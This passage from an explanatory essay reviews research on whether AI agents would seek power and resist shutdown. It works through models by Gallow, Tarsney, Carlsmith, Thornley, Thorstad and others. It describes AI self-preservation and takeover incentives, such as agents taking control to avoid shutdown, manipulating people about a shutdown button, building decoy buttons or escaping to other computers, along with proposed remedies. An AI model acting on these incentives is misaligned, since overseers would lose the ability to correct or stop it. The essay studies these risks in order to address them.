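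That isn't very reassuring. As Tarsney remarks, a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

### Leaving less to chance

The probabilities can be unequal when there are three or more acts. To calculate them, Gallow also assumes that the values of all worlds come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve).

Suppose acts A and B would each certainly lead to a different world, while act C has an equal chance of leading to either of two further worlds. The expected utility of C is the average of two random values, so it tends to be closer to the mean, μ, than a single value. C is therefore less likely than A or B to be exceptionally good or exceptionally bad by the agent's standards. A and B each have about a 35% chance of being the best act, and C has about a 30% chance.

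Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A, and the sum is over all worlds. This is 1 if a single world is certain, about 0.71 if two worlds are equally likely, and 0.5 if four are. If the other acts stay the same, an act is more likely to be best when this number is higher. Gallow illustrates this with three acts that have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen, so the effect can be quite small.

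He also proves that each act in a grand world decision with *n* acts has at least a

1/2ⁿ⁻¹

chance of being chosen. To see why, imagine that C could lead to so many different worlds that its expected utility is almost exactly μ. C is then best whenever all the other acts are worth less than μ, and each of them has a 50% chance of that. The minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four, but only about 0.1% for eleven, so it rules out very little when an agent has many options.

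Gallow sees no reason to think that acts which leave less to chance will generally be on Bostrom's list. An agent can't easily foresee what it will choose after making itself cleverer, so cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance. The survival of a very disruptive agent may also leave more to chance. Trying to get rid of people may not make the future more predictable either, because the result would depend on how they responded.

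Even when a bias makes one act more likely than another, that act may still be unlikely. Gallow points out that someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

### Choices that lead to more choices

An agent that faces a series of decisions can approach them in two ways. A *resolute* agent compares complete plans at the start and sticks to the best one. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and chooses its next step accordingly.

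In one of Gallow's examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either wait or take the prize and end the game. Suppose there are ten prizes and the agent has to take the last one if it gets that far. It has ten possible plans, one for each prize. None of the plans depends on chance, so each has a 10% chance of being best. Nine of them begin by waiting, so a resolute agent has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day.

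A sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, so it also has a 90% chance of waiting. Gallow concludes that both kinds of agent are biased towards choices that leave them more options later, though the size of the bias may differ in more complicated cases.

For a similar reason, an agent is often more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it will soon choose between *a* and *b*, but could first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. If it changes its desires, only one world is possible, where it has the new desires and gets *a*. If it keeps them, it can pick the better of two worlds, one where it gets *a* and one where it gets *b*. If the values of these three worlds come from the same distribution, then two times out of three the best world is one where it keeps its desires.

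Gallow expects this to carry over to many other decisions, though not to all of them.

This bias doesn't imply that the agent will try to survive. In an online discussion of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a 2023 draft of his paper, Gallow explained that the agent is somewhat more likely not to want its desires changed. If it dies, it no longer has those desires, but it hasn't changed them either.

### Russian roulette

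A bias towards more choices isn't always a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again.

Suppose there are at most ten rounds. The agent then has eleven plans, because it can stop before any of the ten rounds or play them all. Ten of those plans begin with Russian roulette. They leave more to chance than the safe option, which makes each of them somewhat less likely to be best. But Gallow finds that a resolute agent is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, even though playing may kill it. A sophisticated agent is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option, but is also biased towards playing.

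The example depends on an unusual rule that leaves an agent with nothing more to decide once it plays safe. Outside games like this, agents that survive usually have more choices to make than agents that die, so a bias towards more choices would usually favour survival too. Gallow claims only that there are decisions where it doesn't. He can't say how common such decisions are, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence might face.

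### Do similar worlds have similar values?

Gallow's most persistent critic in the discussion of *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to comparing complete plans two at a time. An agent could be equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, even if nearly all of the best plans began by improving the agent's technology. The critic thought instrumental convergence was about this first step.

Gallow had pointed out two opposing biases. If gaining power allows more choices later, more plans will begin that way, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He didn't know which bias would be stronger. The critic suggested removing both by imagining a world without chance, where better technology makes actions more effective but doesn't make more of them available. Even in that world, the critic expected most agents to improve their technology first.

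Suppose an agent has three days. On the first, it can walk a mile east, walk a mile west or build a bicycle. On each of the other two days, it goes either east or west, covering ten miles if it built the bicycle and one mile if it didn't. Each first-day choice can be followed in four ways, so there are twelve plans.

If the agent's desires about the twelve resulting histories are independent draws from the same distribution, each plan is equally likely to be best. Four of the twelve plans begin with building the bicycle, so the bicycle has no advantage and only a third of agents will build it. But an agent that wants to get as far east as possible, or as far west as possible, should build it, because it can then travel 20 miles instead of 3. Being able to go further is useful to these agents because their desires follow a pattern.

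Independence is therefore a very important assumption, and several people in the discussion rejected it. If an agent loves a world with a million paperclips, it will probably also like a world with a million and one. Under Gallow's assumption, the first preference is no evidence of the second. Gallow replied to another critic that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked what the right one would be.

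Gallow's critics had two suggestions. One was to use a random process that gives similar values to similar worlds. The other was to use the goals that actual training produces, since any other choice would be arbitrary. The second is better for predicting what real machines will do. But nobody knows which goals training would give a superintelligence, and the critic who suggested it thought it far from obvious that those goals would be dangerous.

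### Power as a wider range of options

Tarsney assumes less about how desires are distributed. His agents assign a utility between 0 and 1 to each of a finite number of outcomes, and he doesn't assume that these utilities are independent. He does assume that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a set of desires more or less likely, much as Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement equally. He also assumes that we can't rule out any range of utilities in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

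He then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two acts, one of which offers more of something, such as power:

- Weak convergence: a random agent is at least as likely to choose the act that offers more.
- Strict convergence: it is more likely to choose that act.
- Absolute convergence: it chooses that act with probability 1.

In each case, the claim has to hold for every distribution of desires that fits his assumptions.

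To define power, Tarsney considers which *lotteries* an agent can bring about. A lottery gives a probability to each outcome. For example, suppose a plot of land will become a park, a factory or a lake. An agent that can choose any of the three has more power over the land than one that can only make a park slightly more likely. In general, an agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries, and Tarsney defines "larger" in four ways:

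| Relation | Position X gives more power than position Y if | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y does, and every slight variation on each | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X would include Y if some outcomes in Y swapped places | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | X would offer everything in Y, and every slight variation, if some outcomes in Y swapped places | Strict |

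The simplest case is inclusion, where one option offers everything another does and more. Suppose option Y lets the agent choose between a park and a factory, while option X also lets it choose a lake. If agents' preferences are random and we ignore ties, a third of agents like the lake best and choose X. The others can get what they want either way, so they choose between X and Y at random, and half of them choose X. In total, two thirds of agents choose X.

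For interiority, suppose Y gives each outcome a 1/3 chance, while X lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 2/3, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three will now choose X. If it values them at 1, 0.5 and 0, Y is worth 0.5 and X is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.75. This agent would even accept any chance below 1/3 of getting the worst outcome in order to have X instead of Y.

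The two permuted relations allow comparisons between positions that offer power over different outcomes. Suppose Y gives the park a 20% chance, the factory 60% and the lake 20%. In X, the park has at least a 40% chance and the others at least 10% each, and the agent decides how to share out the remaining 40%. X doesn't offer Y's lottery, but it does offer the same lottery with the park's and factory's chances swapped, as well as every slight variation on that swapped lottery. An agent that wants only a factory will choose Y, which gives it a 60% chance, because X gives at most 50%. Agents that want only a park or only a lake will choose X. The three kinds of agent are equally common, so two thirds of them choose X.

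Permuted inclusion is less useful, because the extra lotteries may help only agents that would have chosen X anyway. In Tarsney's example, Y gives three outcomes chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. X offers two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Agents choose Y if they prefer the first outcome to the second, and X if they prefer the second to the first. The two kinds of agent are equally common, so X has no advantage despite offering more options.

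Gallow had already warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then it is useful, but free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney accepts that his proofs for inclusion and interiority are fairly elementary, but argues that they are still informative because they show that agents may take risks to gain power and also cover some of the items on Bostrom's list. For example, an agent that survives can choose to do nothing, which leaves it with roughly the same prospects as if it had been destroyed. Survival therefore offers at least as many lotteries as destruction, and usually more. Similarly, an agent that receives free information can ignore it.

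But real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. A scientist who joins a company may gain a bigger laboratory but lose the freedom to publish, so neither job offers everything the other does. As Tarsney says, real agents will rarely if ever face options that one can rank by inclusion or interiority.

### Why no ranking by power is complete

It would be more useful to have a measure that scored every position for power, such that random agents tended to choose the position with the higher score. Tarsney proves that, under his assumptions, no such ranking can cover every pair of positions.

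In the earlier example of the plot of land, the agent in one position can rule out any one of the three outcomes, which leaves the other two with a 1/2 chance each. In the other position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, which leaves the other two with a 1/5 chance each.

Some agents value two of the three outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. If such an agent can rule out the outcome it dislikes, it is certain to get one it likes, so this position is worth 1. If it can only boost an outcome it likes, the position is worth 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it prefers being able to rule one out.

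Other agents are hard to please, valuing one of the three outcomes at 1 and the other two at 0. Such an agent has a 1/2 chance of getting the outcome it wants if it rules out one of the others, and a 3/5 chance if it boosts the one it wants, so it prefers to boost.

A random agent will probably choose the power to rule out if nearly all agents are easy to please, and the power to boost if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's assumptions allow either possibility, since they are symmetric between the three outcomes but don't restrict how many of them an agent is likely to enjoy. So any ranking of the two positions, including a tie, gives the wrong prediction for some distribution of desires.

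Reasonable measures of power have this problem too. Tarsney considers one that takes the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes, then averages over all the sets. On this measure, the power to rule out scores about 0.69 and the power to boost scores 0.65, but hard-to-please agents still choose the power to boost.

We can make a prediction if we assume more about the agent's desires. Suppose its utilities are rescaled so that its favourite outcome has utility 1, its least favourite 0 and the third *u*. Ruling out the worst outcome has expected utility (1 + *u*)/2 and boosting the best has 3/5 + *u*/5, so the agent prefers ruling out the worst if *u* is above 1/3. If the three utilities before rescaling are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the agent has this preference two thirds of the time. The prediction depends on that assumption as well as on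 the agent's rationality.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney argues that power predicts an agent's behaviour better if the agent has a good chance of gaining *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, absolute power lets it get its favourite outcome, so no other position is better by its own standards. This is true of both easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents, so the prediction no longer depends on which kind the agent is.

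In practice, an agent is unlikely to have absolute power, but nearly absolute power is worth almost as much. Suppose an agent can give any of the three outcomes a 99% chance, with the remaining 1% split equally between the other two. For a hard-to-please agent, this power is worth 0.99, compared with 0.6 for the power to boost and 0.5 for the power to rule out. For an easy-to-please agent, it is worth 0.995. That is more than the power to boost is worth, but slightly less than the power to rule out, which guarantees an outcome the agent likes.

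An agent that already expects to get what it wants has little reason to seek more power. Tarsney allows for this exception, and for cases where seeking power has large downsides. He also thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power. His result is most informative about a superintelligence that could dominate everyone else.

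### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Gallow and Tarsney agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Gallow finds that random agents tend to favour choices that allow more choices later, and Tarsney finds that such agents tend to favour positions that offer more lotteries. Gallow denies that the bias he finds is towards power in any natural sense of the word, while Tarsney thinks power consists in having a wider range of lotteries. They therefore disagree partly about the definition of power.

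Gallow and Tarsney also describe outcomes differently. In Gallow's grand world decisions, an agent that seeks power can never end up in the same world as one that doesn't, because the act itself is part of the world. If we applied Tarsney's definitions to worlds this detailed, seeking power could never give an agent every lottery it would have had otherwise. Inclusion would never hold, and neither would either version of interiority. Only permuted inclusion could hold, and it guarantees no more than weak convergence. Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if outcomes are detailed enough.

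Tarsney's description fits a machine that cares only about how many paperclips there are, because it can reach the same number in different ways and doesn't mind which. Gallow's is better for a machine that also cares about how it behaves. Tarsney leaves agents that care about their behavior for later work, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as to dislike it. If so, it might still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But we often do know something about the agent, since developers try to train machines not to seek power.

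Tarsney avoids Gallow's assumption of independence, but he still treats every pair of outcomes alike. In his model, outcomes with a million paperclips and a million and one paperclips are no more likely to have similar values than outcomes with a million paperclips and a park. The objection that agents tend to value similar worlds similarly therefore applies to both Tarsney and Gallow.

Gallow and Tarsney's most important disagreement is about what we can learn without knowing an agent's goals. Gallow thinks we need careful empirical work on what future AI systems will want, if they want anything. Tarsney thinks we can already predict that most agents would be tempted by near-absolute power if it were within reach. The two views are compatible, because a prediction about most possible agents may not be true of the ones that people build. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that real AI systems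 will have anything close to random goals.

Another approach is to assume more about an agent's circumstances. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the strength of convergence arguments still under investigation, but they suggest that AI systems might exist in hostile conditions. People might constantly replace them with better models, take what they produce and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for power or survival would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe.

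Tarsney's model helps explain why. Suppose an agent wants only a park. It could try to gain enough power to give any outcome a 99% chance, but if it failed, it would have no chance of a park. If it has a 90% chance of a park without trying, then trying is worthwhile only if it is at least 91% likely to succeed. If people usually frustrate its plans, so that it has only a 20% chance without trying, then trying is worthwhile if it is slightly more than 20% likely to succeed.

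## When would an agent act on the incentive to seek power?

Most people could do more of what they want if they had a billion dollars, but very few try to get it. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he might well fail and he values the time it would take more than the money.

He thinks arguments about AI often blur this difference, which is Thorstad's distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. The claim that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to gain power could mean either.

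Even Goal Realization has exceptions if having power means having more options. Choosing among many options takes effort, so someone can reasonably prefer a short list that another person has picked. And an agent with far more options than everyone else may provoke resentment and competition.

We also can't assume that power would have few downsides for a superintelligence, because, as Gallow pointed out, that depends on what it dislikes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) takes the argument that an AI would take over seriously, but accepts that disempowering humanity has expected downsides for an AI as well as expected benefits, and that we shouldn't expect an AI to try it if the downsides are greater.

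### What has to be true of the agent

Carlsmith's February 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* offers a way to make this comparison. In it, he says some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. In his terms, an AI "goes rogue" if it seeks power in harmful ways that nobody intended. He then describes the conditions that must hold before an AI would do this as a means to something else.

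Some of the conditions are about agency. The AI must be able to make plans and choose between them, and a plan must guide its behaviour. A language model that writes a plan for a bank robbery isn't necessarily following that plan. The AI must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers must include going rogue.

Other conditions are about motivation. The AI must care at least a little about how its actions affect the world, and it must care about a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI that has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes might benefit from hacking into more computers, but it may not have time.

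Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet these conditions, or nearly meet them, because such agents are useful. He is much less sure about the last condition, which is that going rogue must be the AI's best option overall. He illustrates it with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to abandon her normal life and live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on four things:

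- satisfaction: how happy she is to carry on with her job;
- ambition: how much she wants $10 million that she can spend only while on the run;
- inhibition: how much she dislikes the lying and stealing involved;
- failure aversion: how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt, especially one where the police catch her.

### How likely must success be?

We can turn this into a simple calculation for an agent that maximises expected utility. The zero point and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so let a failed attempt to gain power be worth 0 and a successful one 1. Let C be the value of complying on this scale, and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds. An attempt is then worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so the agent gains by trying only if

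*p* > C.

If complying is worth 0.9, for example, the agent needs a chance of success above 90%. The employee has a 50% chance, so she would steal the money only if her present life was worth less than 0.5 on this scale.

C depends on all three outcomes, because

C = (value of complying − value of failing) / (value of succeeding − value of failing).

This shows why unbounded goals are dangerous. Suppose the machine that calculates digits of pi will produce 100 million digits if it complies, 10 billion if it seizes more computers, and none if it tries and fails. C is then 0.01, so any chance of success above 1% makes the attempt worthwhile. By contrast, suppose an agent's only goal is to deliver a correct translation tonight, and it has a 99.9% chance of doing so if it complies. Even total control of the world could add only 0.1 percentage points to that, so C is at least 0.999.

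Making failure worse raises C. If an agent values success at 100, complying at 50 and failure at 0, C is 0.5. If people's response to failed attempts lowers the agent's value for failure to −100, C rises to 150/200, or 0.75.

Greater capability raises *p*. Its effect on C is less clear, because a more capable agent could do more with power but could also achieve more by complying. If the pi machine became able to calculate a billion digits while complying, but could still calculate only 10 billion by seizing computers, C would rise from 0.01 to 0.1. A higher C protects people only while *p* stays below it.

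Risk aversion usually raises the threshold. Suppose the pi machine values a result at the square root of the number of digits, so a result must have four times as many digits to be worth twice as much. With the original numbers, C is then √0.01 = 0.1, and the machine needs a 10% chance of success instead of 1%. However, risk aversion can also favour resistance if complying is the bigger gamble. Suppose that if the machine complies, there is a 50% chance that people will switch it off before it starts, and otherwise it will calculate 100 million digits. If it escapes to a slower computer, it is certain to calculate 40 million. A machine that cared only about the average would comply, because complying yields an average of 50 million digits. The risk-averse machine would escape, because √40,000,000 is about 6,300 and half of √100,000,000 is only 5,000.

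Finally, the agent might dislike what it has to do to gain power. If this lowers the value of trying by *k* on the same scale, whether or not the attempt succeeds, the agent gains by trying only if *p* > C + *k*. When C is 0.9, a *k* of 0.05 raises the threshold to 95%, and with a *k* of 0.1 the agent gains nothing by trying, even if success is certain.

### The threat of shutdown

People's own behaviour affects what an agent can expect from complying. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an agent that earns the same reward at every step until people shut it down. It can comply, or it can take control, after which nobody can ever shut it down. Suppose the reward is 1, the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99, and there is a 1% chance of shutdown at each step. Complying is worth

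1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.

If the agent takes control, it loses the reward for the first step but keeps all the later ones, which are worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99. It would therefore take control unless doing so reduced its reward by a further 49 steps' worth or so. A less patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, would comply even if taking control lost it no further reward, because complying is worth about 9.2 and taking control only 9.

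Saklakov assumes taking control always works. If an attempt could fail and leave the agent with nothing, the patient agent would need a chance of success above about 51%. But if people became ten times as likely to shut it down at each step, complying would be worth only about 9, and a chance of success just over 9% would be enough. So people who are quick to shut down an agent they distrust may give it more reason to resist. Saklakov also proves that no stable peace is possible in the model if the agent loses nothing by trying to take control, because people who know this will want to shut it down first.

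The model treats the choice as now or never, which makes sense if nothing changes over time. But an agent that expects to become more capable can also comply now and seek power later. When the chance of success is 30%, an agent for which C is 0.5 will comply, just like an agent for which C is 0.99. If the chance rises to 60%, only the first agent will become dangerous.

### When success is nearly certain

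Carlsmith uses his framework to explain why earlier writers found power-seeking so easy to predict. They mostly imagined a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many ways. It wouldn't have to worry about failing, and if it disliked one route to power, it could take another. In the calculation, *p* is then close to 1 and *k* is close to 0, so the agent needs to value taking over only slightly more than its best alternative.

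An agent can't avoid every objection by choosing a different route to power. If it objects to lying, it might find an honest route. But every route ends with people losing control of their future, so an agent that objects to that will object to all of them. If it objects strongly enough to prefer complying over succeeding, it won't seek power however likely success is.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence could take over easily if progress is extremely fast, because people could use the somewhat weaker AIs that would already exist to improve computer security and watch the new system. He thinks researchers have concentrated too much on two extremes: AIs we could trust with any amount of power, and safeguards that would work however bad an AI's motives were. In everyday life, people prevent crime both by teaching children that it is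 wrong and by making it hard to get away with.

The calculation supports him here, because small safeguards can be enough when C is high. If an agent's task is modest and C is 0.98, seeking power would gain it only 0.02 even if success were certain. A dislike of the means worth 0.03 would stop it, and so would a 3% chance of failure. Neither would stop the pi machine when C is 0.01.

### Modest goals and short horizons

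One way to keep C high is to build only agents with modest, short-term goals. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AIs that plan over unlimited periods, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. But people will want AIs to help a company grow over five years or to manage a retirement fund. An AI could also acquire a longer horizon by accident. For example, training it to be harmless might make it want to minimise harm in the distant future as well.

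Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, argues that an agent impatient enough to accept shutdown would also be less useful. Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts. It can discover 50 facts now, after which people will shut it down, or it can spend the first step preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts in the second. It will accept shutdown if its discount factor per step is below 50/101, or about 0.495. But it would also choose 50 facts now over 101 at the next step when nobody was threatening to shut it down, so it would be bad at any research that needed preparation. More patient agents are more useful, but they will give up more to avoid shutdown. For this approach to work, people would have to ensure that interfering with shutdown required the agent to give up more than it was willing to.

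### A button with the right reward

Another way is to design an agent that has no reason to resist correction, whatever its goals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) defines an agent as *corrigible* if it at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

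They reject adding a penalty for deception, because an agent with a reason to mislead people would then search for ways to do so that didn't meet the definition of deception. They think building a machine that carried out this search would be a mistake, even if the search was likely to fail.

They study a simple case in which the agent follows its normal goal unless someone presses a shutdown button, and then gets a fixed reward for shutting down. The difficulty is choosing the reward. For example, suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance people will press the button. The agent can manipulate people to lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort would reduce the value of normal operation to 9.

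If the reward for shutting down is 7, leaving people alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5. Discouraging them from pressing the button is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, so the agent will discourage them. If the reward is 11, leaving them alone is worth 10.5 and encouraging them to press the button is worth 10.8. The agent might then do something alarming to get people to press it. It leaves people alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25, and this range narrows if the agent gives up less reward by manipulating people.

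A reward of exactly 10 would work at first. But if the agent won the lottery and could achieve much more by running normally, it would again have a reason to protect itself. Soares and colleagues therefore examine *utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong that adjusts the reward so that the agent always expects to get as much if people press the button as if they don't. The agent then has no reason to give up anything to change the chance of a press.

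One problem with making an agent indifferent to shutdown is that it behaves as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button, so it won't make even a tiny sacrifice to keep shutdown working in the systems it builds. For instance, if it writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site, it won't go to any trouble to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button.

The agent can also gain by pressing the button after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 if the button isn't pressed, and the adjustment gives it the same 10 after tails. Soares and colleagues thought some form of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix this problem, but they found the first problem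 harder and concluded that there was no satisfactory solution yet.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) deliberately set the reward high. They propose giving an AI the final goal of shutting down, so that if it ever escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. The danger is that an AI that couldn't reach its own shutdown button would manipulate people into pressing it. They argue that this problem isn't so serious.

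### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) considers a robot that wants whatever a certain person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so proposing it is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, this result closely resembles the theorem about free evidence, because the robot learns from the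 person's decision whether the plan is good.

The robot has less reason to defer if people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, proposing the plan is worth 7 − 10*e*, which is more than 4 only if *e* is below 30%. So the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong about the plan than the robot is. If it is 99% sure that the plan is good, it should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

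A superintelligence might often regard us as we regard the toddler. It could be right about the plan, but it could also be confidently wrong about what people want. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it could learn the answer from them, but it would still resist when they tried to stop it from drugging everyone. Uncertainty makes an agent defer only if it treats people's objections as evidence about its real goal.

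An AI may also avoid shutdown because it and a person each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can happen even if the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what the AI wants. For example, an AI might know that an odd-looking software update is safe, while a person who can't check would sensibly stop it. Measures that seem likely to help, such as giving the two more information, can sometimes make the problem worse.

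An agent could also welcome oversight without doubting its goal. *The Veto Variable* points out that people's power to intervene may help an agent that expects them to catch its mistakes in pursuing that goal. That reason, too, would weaken if the agent came to make fewer mistakes than its overseers.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks when an agent would leave its shutdown button alone. In the basic model, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Its choice affects only how likely they are to press it. Thornley proves that the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The proof assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers a higher chance of the outcome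 it likes more, and doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button.

A second theorem shows why it is difficult for an agent to avoid this by having no preference about the button. Suppose an agent can live a short or a long life, can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either, and always prefers more facts for the same length of life. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 3 facts, it must prefer a long life with 4 facts to a short life with 3. An agent with complete and transitive preferences can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one, so it will usually have a reason to interfere with the button.

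Developers could train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, which would break one of the theorem's assumptions. Thornley doubts this would give enough assurance. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still mislead people about whether they need to press it, build a decoy button, or make a copy of itself that ignores the real one. Training against each of these tricks might teach the agent to avoid only those tricks. Even a general dislike of tampering might be too weak if the agent found an opportunity far better than any it had met in training. In terms of the earlier calculation, people don't know how large *k* is, and a good enough opportunity could reduce C until *k* no longer mattered.

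### Does it matter that people ask?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that Thornley's model leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. If Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it than not. But once Thorstad tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Similarly, an agent could generally prefer to keep running but prefer to shut down when asked.

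A request to stop might change the agent's mind in two ways. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about avoiding disaster has a new reason to stop. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes might also object to tampering with the button after a request, even if it wouldn't have objected before.

Both reasons require the agent to care about people. A paperclip maximiser that receives the same request learns mainly that people are about to switch it off, which gives it a reason to act quickly. Thorstad accepts that defenders could assume agents will be largely unconcerned with morality and human preferences, but he says they have to argue for this. It isn't enough to show, as Thornley does, that it would be hard to make an agent that always does what we want. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what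 he wants, though he isn't afraid it will eat him. He grants that some current models have resisted shutdown in tests, but considers this weak evidence about what an AI would do if carrying on meant an existential catastrophe.

Thornley and Thorstad are partly answering different questions. Thornley asks how engineers could be sure that an agent won't interfere with shutdown, while Thorstad asks whether the theorems show that preventing catastrophic resistance is difficult. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show this without further assumptions about what the agent cares about. But a developer who can't tell how much an agent cares about people would still have good reason to want assurance that it won't interfere with shutdown.

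### Agents with no preference about their lifespan

Thornley proposes giving up completeness, so that agents can have preferential gaps about how long they live. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, suggest training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. The fact-discovering agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in a short life, and 5 to 4 in a long one. But it would have no preference between any short life and any long one, however many facts each contained. It would therefore have a reason to work well while it was running, but plausibly wouldn't spend resources on changing how long it ran. *The Veto Variable*, which argues that human control gives agents with settled goals a reason to resist it, concedes that its argument doesn't apply to agents like these.

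To produce such agents, the researchers use a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length of life, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random. They measure its *neutrality* by

−Σ P(*l*) log₂ P(*l*),

where P(*l*) is the probability that the agent's life has length *l*. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

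Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to more capable learning agents and to language models. The agents learned to collect coins in simple grid worlds almost as well as possible for each length of game, while choosing between lengths nearly at random. The researchers also gave four language models chances to give something up in order to influence when shutdown happened, in a setting unlike their training. In the version of the results in the online post of the same name, the share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models trained with an ordinary reward. This is encouraging, but the training did not eliminate the behaviour, and a superintelligence would have far more ways to interfere.

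Thorstad's main objection is that such agents would often be worse at their jobs. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect 2 coins in a longer one. An ordinary agent will press the button and get 2, while a neutral agent will press it half the time and average 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time and average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

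How much this matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If a company wants its software agent to work for another week, it can leave the agent running, and the agent doesn't need to want the extra time. It would matter more for a robot exploring the sea floor, where nobody could recharge it, because a neutral robot might have no reason to save enough power to finish the survey.

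## Why would power-seeking end in catastrophe for people?

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, because each could be certain of getting any order they chose.

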